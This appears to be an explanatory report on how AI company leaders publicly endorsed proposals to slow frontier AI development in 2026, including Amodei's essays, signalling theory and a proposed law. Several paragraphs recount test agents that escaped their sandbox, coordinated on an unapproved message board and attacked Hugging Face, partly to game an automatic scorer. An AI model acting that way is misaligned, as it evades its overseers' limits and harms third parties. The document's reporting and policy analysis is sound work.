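# Technology leaders' public endorsements of AI safety proposals and their influence on policy

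## What an endorsement is, and what happened in 2026

Heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and other well-known technologists often publicly support proposals to make AI safer. They sign open letters or voluntary accords, or reply approvingly to a rival's essay, and most attach conditions. Governments and the public pay attention because these people know the systems better than almost anyone outside their companies. The same people also compete to build those systems faster, which makes their endorsements hard to interpret.

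The clearest case is from September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, publicly agreed. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models of their time.

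### Terms

An endorsement is a public statement by a named person or company supporting a proposal that someone else has made. Altman's reply to Amodei's essay is therefore an endorsement, but the essay itself is not. A qualification is a condition, reservation or omission that limits what the endorser has committed to. The condition in "We will slow down if our competitors do" is easy to spot, but omissions are easier to miss. For example, a leader who praises a three-part plan but discusses only one part leaves their position on the other two unstated.

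In 2026, leaders mostly endorsed pacing, which means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to take enough time to align their models (making them reliably do what their developers intend) and to let outsiders confirm it. He said explicitly that he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

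A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing or releasing some class of AI models. The boundary between pausing and pacing is not always sharp, because a company can pause one activity to pace its overall development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). Neither company stopped building new models. Amodei distinguishes the two ideas in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable and, in the same paragraph, asked for it to go slower.

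Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which can then do more of the building. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. The same month the technology news site SiliconANGLE described it as hypothetical and noted that no AI lab had announced a working version. These accounts probably don't conflict, because AI can be doing some of the work today without yet doing all of it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the distinction Amodei drew in his second essay between AI that helps people with development and "full" recursive self-improvement, where an AI builds its successor with no human taking part.

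An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Amodei bases the idea on banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. In his version, the evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Examining training matters because an assessor who sees only the finished model can't see what went wrong while it was being developed.

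With these terms in hand, it is possible to be more exact about what a leader has done by speaking up. He may have:

1. agreed that a risk exists;
2. supported a direction, such as slower progress;
3. supported a specific measure, such as a fixed waiting period before a new model goes to work on its successor;
4. bound his company to do something.

Press coverage tends to treat these four as one. Amodei's first essay contains all of them, though they differ widely in scope. He called the risks serious, said that the industry must slow down, listed three steps for slowing down, and committed Anthropic to one of those steps, the embedded evaluators. The other two require action by rival companies and governments, so Anthropic could not have carried them out alone. A rival who replies "I agree" might be agreeing to any of the four.

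Promising a measure is also different from carrying it out, and a company can do either without the other. Anthropic announced its commitment to embedded evaluators in September, and Amodei reported in the second essay that the company had begun working with them. He also disclosed there that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but according to Diario TI he presented this and the company's other voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

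### The events of 2026

The main events came within five months:

- 11 July: AI agents under test at OpenAI begin an attack on the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face.
- 28 July: employees of AI companies publish an open letter about the pace of AI development.
- 26 August: OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports on the attack.
- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns and warns in public that AI could kill everyone.
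- 12 September: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and other technology leaders start to reply.
- 29 September: President Donald Trump and six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement.
- 30 November: Amodei publishes his second essay, this time about legislation.

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without access to the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then into the infrastructure of Hugging Face,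 which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents the scale of the incident. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

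Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. An oversight in the test's design had given many of them tasks with no solution, and they kept trying. OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The two accounts differ a little on motive. OpenAI named attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver, while METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. They were trying to get past a check that they wrongly believed the scorer performed, so the effort gained them nothing.

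METR's investigation was independent, with some limits. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They also did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI itself said that one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant the agents' communication was. METR's visit resembled embedded evaluation, but it was brief, required an invitation, and took place after the incident.

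On 26 August, more than two weeks before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", delayed some of its training runs, and wrote that it would pace capabilities when its safeguards needed the time. When Altman endorsed pacing in September, he was agreeing to a direction his company had already put in writing, so the essay probably influenced him less than it would otherwise seem. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down (the other was recursive self-improvement) and said every frontier company should behave as if the incident had happened to them.

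Coxon's resignation came between the two. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving because both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Huamani). He added that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than in the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to SiliconANGLE.

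The post reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days later Forlini (2026), writing in *Fortune*, put it at over 150 million views and complained that Coxon had not told anyone what to do about the danger. On the scale above, Coxon and Hubinger affirmed a risk, and Coxon clearly disliked where things were heading, but neither proposed a specific measure for politicians to adopt. Amodei proposed three such measures four days after the resignation. Coxon's complaint was also narrower than it appeared in the headlines. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

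### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when a false one is about as easy to make as a true one. A post in favour of slower AI is close to the pure case, since an executive can write it just as easily without meaning it. Cheap talk still gives listeners some information. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure rival states about its use of powerful AI, and treats private diplomatic assurances as the textbook example of cheap talk. It still counts them as weak evidence, because officials who keep stressing the same goals over a long period are somewhat more likely to mean what they say.

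A costly signal is an act whose costs would deter someone who did not mean it. Political scientists long worked with two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), applied all four to AI. The kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it.

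| Kind | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks the promise pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, in one payment or many | No | Continuing verification, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
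| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the right conduct earns some of the money back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET's general definition of a costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender suffers a loss if they back down. Strictly, this describes tying hands and fits the other types badly. A company that has built a testing laboratory, for example, has spent the money whether or not it later keeps its word. Sunk costs like this are informative because they show what the sender was willing to give up.

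Real cases rarely fall under one heading. Anthropic's public promise to host embedded evaluators ties its hands, because dropping them now would embarrass the company. The promise also resembles an installment cost, because the evaluators take up staff time and reduce the company's secrecy for as long as they stay. The six-week delay is a sunk cost, because Anthropic can't get the weeks back. CSET's researchers classed an earlier Anthropic decision, to hold back Claude until a competitor had released a similar product, as an installment cost, because the company lost business by waiting. No corporate case from 2026 illustrates reducible costs as neatly. Patell and Guest suggest that states put a deposit in escrow, which they would forfeit by breaking a commitment and recover by honouring it, and a company could in principle do the same.

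Quek also tested the four kinds of cost in experiments. Each could raise credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did when the costs were low. This is a reason for caution about small gestures, and perhaps for regulators to prefer arrangements that let a company recover its costs through good behaviour.

### A worked example

This example uses only invented numbers to illustrate how much a post can differ from an act that requires sacrifice. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

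Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a slowdown is needed. In 1,000 situations like the present one, a slowdown would then be needed in 300 and not in the other 700. Suppose also that a leader posts in support of a slowdown 80% of the time when it is needed and 60% of the time when it is not, since supporting safety is good publicity either way. That makes 240 posts in the first group and 420 in the second. A slowdown is needed in 240 of the 660 situations with a post, or about 36%, so the post raises the listener's estimate only slightly.

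Now suppose the leader delays an important model at real expense. Say this happens 40% of the time when a slowdown is needed and 5% of the time when it isn't. That gives 120 delays in the first case and 35 in the second, so a slowdown is needed in about 77% of the 155 delays.

The delay shifts the listener's belief further than the post does, even though it is rarer in both groups, because the shift depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods. For the post that ratio is 80 to 60, or about 1.3. For the delay it is 40 to 5, or 8. An act's expense matters only because it usually lowers the second number, but it doesn't always. A company might want a delay anyway, because a data centre is late or because a reputation for caution helps it with customers and lawmakers. If such motives raised the 5% to 20%, the same delay would leave the listener at about 46%. Huamani noted that Anthropic and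 OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is worth asking what else they gain from looking careful.

Several endorsements together can also look stronger than they are. On the numbers above, three posts from leaders who had each made up their minds separately would raise the listener's estimate from 30% to about 50%. That calculation doesn't apply to three replies to the same essay, because each leader can see what the others have said, and every reply makes agreeing easier and dissenting more awkward. A refusal can carry more information than an agreement. If leaders usually post support, a leader who conspicuously doesn't should lower the listener's estimate to about 18%, unless that leader has some private reason to keep quiet.

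The example also has a gap, because signalling theory is mostly about whether a speaker is sincere, while the listener here wants to know whether a slowdown is needed. A speaker's sincerity helps answer that only if the speaker is well informed. Coxon, for example, left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his, and told Axios that he had nothing more to gain from raising its valuation. (He still owned shares in OpenAI, though his post attacked OpenAI as well.) Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he is right. His years inside two frontier companies are a better reason to take his view of the danger seriously.

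### Why a sincere promise may not hold

Even a costly signal is evidence about its sender only at the time it is sent. Patell and Guest identify two problems this creates for states. In the power shift problem, a penalty that deters a country today may look trivial once AI has made the country far more powerful. In the type shift problem, a country's leaders change their minds or are replaced.

Companies are not states, and a company that breaks its word can still face lawsuits and lose customers. But both problems seem to apply to companies too. If AI systems do come to build their successors, a few months' lead could be worth much more than it is now, while dropping a safety promise would be about as embarrassing as it is today. Boards replace chief executives, and a stock market listing brings in owners who made no promises. Patell and Guest go further about sunk costs, arguing that a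 state with aggressive plans would accept them as readily as a peaceful one, because it has even more to gain from lulling its rivals. By the same reasoning, outsiders could learn little from a frontier company's six-week delay about what it will do when the stakes are higher. That seems too strong for the companies of 2026, which are close competitors and lose something real by waiting, but it would be a better argument against trusting a company that was already far ahead.

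*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats good conduct by AI companies as a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning firms can't adopt better practices alone. On that view, an endorsement that reveals little about its author might still be worth something if it makes other companies more willing to adopt such practices.

To assess Anthropic's delay, an outsider most needs the second number in the ratio, which is how likely the company was to postpone the run anyway. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic chose it to hold itself to a higher standard. Amodei is describing the company's motive, and he has the most interest in how others read the delay. Checking his account would require access to the company's internal plans.

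## Amodei's case for slowing down together

Amodei wants the law to put outsiders to work inside Anthropic and every other frontier company, where they could check an account like that. He reached that position over three essays in 2026. In June he asked for a law that would let the US government keep dangerous models off the market. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, and in November he outlined a law that would require it to.

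### June: rules modelled on aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei started from the premise that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. Before that piece, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. It backed three, in California, New York and Illinois.

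He defended that modest record by arguing that a stricter law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have aimed at the wrong things. Anthropic had made the same mistake with its own voluntary rules. When it wrote a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, he said, requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list omitted some of the biggest risks.

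Amodei changed his mind about binding rules because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at cyberattacks that he thought models like it could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pass third-party tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. If a model presented an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations to do so. Companies would also have to report safety incidents promptly and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up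 a trained model, from theft.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, but Amodei was not asking anyone to slow down. His proposal worked like aircraft regulation, in which an aircraft that passes its tests may fly and the FAA does not decide how soon the manufacturer releases the next one. He said that AI might one day resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, and that stronger measures might then be necessary. He declined to propose any at the time, writing "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves", but three months later he was asking for more.

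### September: why he changed his mind

By September Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough unless companies also slowed the growth of capabilities. The first of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, which he described as the main cause of drastically faster progress since roughly the summer. If safety research doesn't accelerate by the same amount, people will understand less about each new model than about the one before.

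He has some independent support for this. Diario TI, drawing on a TechCrunch report, wrote that METR had found Anthropic's rate of progress almost doubling within a year, mostly because the company was using its own AI. Anthropic kept much of the evidence secret for commercial reasons, so other researchers can't check the finding.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei accepted that the incident was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he argued that the damage was small because the agents had limited abilities. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more skilled swarm with the same bad behaviour could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered no calculation for either number, so both are best read as a well-informed guess. His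 argument doesn't depend much on them, though, because it requires only that capabilities are growing faster than companies are learning to make models behave. The acceleration he describes would widen that gap.

### Why slow down now, when he opposed it in 2023

Amodei still thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when companies build it badly.

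A delay in 2023 would have postponed informative models and dangerous ones by about the same amount, leaving the period between them just as short. Researchers gain the most if the slowdown comes after models are worth studying and before they are too dangerous to study. Amodei believes the industry is in that period now. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if pacing added "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and they used that time to advance alignment.

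The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei wants companies to do with the time gained by slowing down. They should work on alignment, interpretability (the science of understanding what happens inside a model), testing, and what he calls "operational excellence", which roughly means not making avoidable mistakes. This last item may be the one most directly connected to the events of July. OpenAI gave agents tasks with no solution and failed to act on early signs of trouble, and a less hurried company might have avoided both errors without any advance in alignment research.

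Amodei also argued that society needs more time to debate how it will use AI. This reason would have applied in 2023 too, because the debate doesn't depend on having advanced models to experiment on, and starting then would have given legislators three more years for it. His case against the earlier pause therefore works for technical research but is much weaker for politics.

### Three steps

The September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

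1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants evaluators to check AI companies' practices as closely as supervisors check banks, "at the level of nuts and bolts", as The Indian Express quotes him. A supervisor on a bank's premises can read the loan files, talk to staff and find out whether the bank follows its own rules. Outsiders see the results of the bank's lending in its published accounts months later.

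He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts a training run or how it uses a model internally. A company that promised to wait could therefore cheat, and one that kept its promise would suspect the others. Evaluators at every company could report whether each was keeping to a shared limit, without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

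The comparison with bank supervisors is weaker on authority, because they work for the state and have legal powers. The evaluators Amodei described in September would come from third parties such as METR, and his proposal gave them no such powers, so a company that disliked a report could ignore it. He did ask governments to make the arrangement compulsory for other frontier companies, and in November he moved closer to the banking model.

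Amodei preferred to use law for coordination among democratic countries. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which opposes the plan, quotes him as saying that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective way to pace AI development, since regulation would reach those unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily while legislators worked. He acknowledged that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. The word "unchecked" also suggests that a company could still advance quickly if somebody had checked that its progress was safe.

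In June, Amodei wanted democracies to form a coalition that shared chips among its members and denied them to adversaries, and he hoped that other countries would eventually find membership too attractive to refuse. In September he also proposed coordinating directly with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify their compliance. He still wanted to stop China from buying advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stealing models, or copying them through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

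### The race to the top

Amodei's argument for why a company worried about dangerous AI might still build it predates the pacing proposal, and he set it out at length in November. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers work and how well societies govern them, rather than being fixed, as people sometimes imagine. He therefore believes that a careful company at the frontier can lower the risk for everyone, including the risk from other companies' models. He calls this the "race to the top".

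Amodei has clarified that the phrase means Anthropic should show that responsible practices are possible and let competition spread them, not that it should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. They also compete with Anthropic for staff, so when a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects among customers and the media.

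Amodei admits a tension in this strategy. Anthropic has more influence on its rivals' safety practices if it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. The AI newsletter thezvi replies that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. It also notes his concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. If so, the strategy gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the frontier but a weaker reason to push it forward.

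The race to the top seems hard to apply to slowing down. A company loses very little by publishing a safety technique, and may even win recruits, but if it slows down and nobody follows, it falls behind and loses some of its influence over the others. That is presumably why Amodei committed Anthropic alone to the evaluators in September but asked for industry-wide agreement on speed. He says his theory of change remains the same, but in November he asked for a law that would compel every rival, which is a different method from leading by example.

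### November: a law with five parts

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed voluntary efforts such as the White House Accord but wanted a binding law, arguing that a single company abandoning its promises would be enough to endanger the public. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi). The law he proposes would apply only to frontier companies, and he set out five principles for it.

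The June proposal would have applied mainly when a company released a model. Under the first of the new principles, companies would have to assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would check whether the model was aligned and whether they could monitor it and keep it secure, and they would publicly disclose serious incidents. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column with a close summary of the plan, adds that companies would share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. Moving the rules to this earlier stage makes sense because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an internal test, which a law that began at release would not have covered.

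Amodei's second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. If a model presented an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, as in June, but now also its training and internal use. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supported the power to block models but doubted that any process could avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He would still rather let the government decide than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and argues for a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

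Third, every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. They could work for the government or for private organisations with a government licence. Either way, they would have firmer standing than evaluators invited by the company.

The fourth principle is a waiting period before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successors. Under the fifth, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements a company must meet to pass them. The agency could stop a company from training or deploying a model too capable for the protections around it. According to Hot Air's summary, it would not have to show an imminent danger first. This is the biggest change from the June proposal, which would have required the government to find that a particular model presented an unacceptable risk.

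Amodei also considered pacing AI development by capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. He preferred thresholds, while Lifland prefers caps. Thresholds have the advantage of restricting only the models that seem dangerous, whereas a cap would slow harmless research too. But inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether a model's protections are good enough.

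### How the waiting period slows the loop

Amodei places full recursive self-improvement, with no human taking part, at one end of a spectrum. The other end includes things AI companies have done for years, such as using models to write code that filters data or makes their chips run more efficiently. He thinks the full version would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to attempt. He wrote that AI can't yet do this but may be able to in the near future.

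Amodei proposed limiting the speed of self-improvement, since a ban on full self-improvement alone would be hard to enforce. A company could evade such a ban by keeping a few people nominally involved. Under his proposal, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for a period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially, and narrow exceptions would probably allow work on safety, alignment and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he compared the proposal to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which operators lower to absorb neutrons and keep the chain reaction from running away.

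The comparison works because self-improvement is also a chain reaction. A better model speeds up research, which produces another better model sooner. Under the rule, research can go only as fast as the best model that has completed its waiting period allows.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a company needs 180 days to build a new model, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. The next model then takes 90 days, the one after that 45, and so on. During a waiting period, the company keeps working with the best model the rule allows. The table shows the day it finishes each model, including under a 14-day wait, the length Anthropic has chosen for its own trial.

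| New model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Second | 270 | 277 | 315 |
| Third | 315 | 329 | 405 |
| Fourth | 338 | 359 | 450 |
| Fifth | 349 | 377 | 495 |

The 90-day rule has no effect on the first model and delays the second by 45 days. By the fifth model the delay has grown to 146 days, longer than the waiting period itself, because each late model delays the ones after it. The rule therefore delays a company little while progress is slow and much more once AI starts to speed it up. It also gives people more time to find out whether a model is safe to use in building its successor. The fifth model comes 45 days after the fourth under the rule, compared with only 11 days without it.

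Real research won't follow such a neat pattern. Lifland used a far more detailed model of AI progress and assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027. He projected that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the corresponding delays were about two and four weeks. These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule would cover every small improvement, which Lifland called generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might escape it by improving its models in many small steps.

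If Lifland is roughly right, the waiting period would provide only a fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from longer waits or from the capability thresholds.

### States, lawsuits and export controls

A federal AI law could bar US states from making their own rules (preemption). Amodei opposes this in most areas. In 2025 he fought a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, calling it "far too blunt", as Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reported. At the time he wanted a national rule requiring companies to disclose their safety policies. By November 2026 he wanted any federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further. By saying "mainly" and "in most areas", he left room for some preemption, but he did not say where. Anthropic's own lobbyists had promoted a draft bill in October that would have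 overridden certain state laws.

Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law. If an AI company fails to take reasonable care and someone is harmed as a result, that person should be able to sue, and complying with the new safety rules should not shield the company from liability. He wants regulation as well, and disagrees with people who argue that the threat of lawsuits is enough to make companies careful. His position seems sensible for the risks he worries about most, because a company can't pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe, and a court can act only after the harm has happened.

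In the last part of his programme, he asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, and strengthen protection against theft and distillation. According to InfoCom, this fits with a proposal to go slower because a larger American lead would give US companies room to develop their models more carefully.

Amodei promised to make the law "one of my top priorities as Anthropic’s CEO", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He promised to advocate for as much of the five principles as possible, which would let him support a bill with only some of them.

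### Why he still rejects a pause

Amodei fears that AI could soon take over the internet, but he thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

Only the first of these reasons depends on what other countries do, so a verified pause that included China would remove it but leave the other two. The newsletter thezvi has therefore asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. His answer would show whether he objects to a pause itself or only thinks nobody can arrange one. The newsletter also complains that he never explains why he is confident that companies can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.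 Without a stated test, outsiders can't tell what would trigger his promise to stop.

The worry about authoritarian states also limits how far he can slow down. Diario TI reports his estimate that American companies' models are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown of a year or two in the United States alone would use up that lead. His plan therefore depends on Chinese developers slowing down too, either by agreement or because export controls hold them back. Lifland goes further, arguing that making AI safe will take many years and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious about a deal.

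### What he leaves open

In September, Karpf asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. By then Amodei had called for both regulation and voluntary agreement, without saying who would set the pace. In November he gave a clearer answer, saying that a "qualified agency" would set it, and gave as an example CAISSI, the AI safety body at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. His answer leaves open what would make an agency qualified and how to keep politicians from pressuring it. He had raised the danger of political favouritism in June.

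He also has not said what unit he would use to measure pace. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, an observer can pick a level, estimate when companies would have reached it without pacing, and see whether they reached it later. Amodei speaks of the rate at which capabilities improve, but measuring that rate requires a scale for capability. The waiting period is at least specified in days, though someone must still decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last.

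Amodei welcomed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as a common scale. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that companies calculate it differently, which makes comparisons difficult. A model's skill at predicting text also may not show how dangerous it would be as an agent with access to a computer network.

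The hardest question Amodei's proposal leaves open is who decides that safety has caught up, and on what evidence. The agency would set the requirements, but Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds and no standard of proof. This is defensible, because his own experience with rigid lists suggests that any numbers Congress wrote into law would soon be out of date, and an agency could revise them. But it means nobody can yet tell how much his law would slow AI development. The agency would also depend heavily on companies' own risk assessments, and thezvi doubts that anyone can specify an assessment that a determined company couldn't game. In a deeper objection reported by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, so a dangerous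 model could go ahead with official approval.

A similar problem affects the exception for safety work during the waiting period. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as alignment research, but it can also make the model a better researcher. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer, notes that in Anthropic's voluntary 14-day trial the company itself decides what counts as safety work. Under a law, the agency or the embedded evaluators could decide, but Amodei has not said which would have the final say.

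## What the leaders who agreed said, and what they have done since

The title of Amodei's September essay echoes an open letter that he and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies had signed six weeks earlier. By the time Altman and Hassabis agreed with him in September, senior members of their staffs had publicly endorsed a milder version of the idea.

### The July letter

Employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they wanted Washington to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. Fortune (2026) described the tools as something to have ready in case they became necessary, so someone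 who thought AI was progressing at a safe speed could have signed. The word "automated" also limits the request to AI that does the work of AI research, leaving out other kinds of progress.

That modesty probably helps explain why the list is so broad. Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A senior employee's signature evidently doesn't commit the employer, since Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, while its chief executive declined in September to support a slowdown.

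*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the day of publication, contains 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's staff made up 47% of the signatories, although Google and Meta employ far more people. A few days later, the software developer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

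Almost a quarter of the signatories on akrolsmir's copy of the letter (267 people) signed anonymously. A chief executive could sign without consequence, since the letter asked nothing of his company. Some employees apparently thought signing might hurt them. If they were right, a junior researcher's named signature is slightly better evidence of conviction than Amodei's.

OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the July letter as companies, though doing so placed no obligation on either. In June, Anthropic had written that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and said its research institute would help build the systems for a credible slowdown. OpenAI had argued the day before that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. The letter fit both positions because it called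 for an option to slow down and asked a government to help create it.

### Altman and OpenAI

Altman replied to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outsiders can check that promise more easily than his agreement about pace, which doesn't settle how fast is too fast or who would decide.

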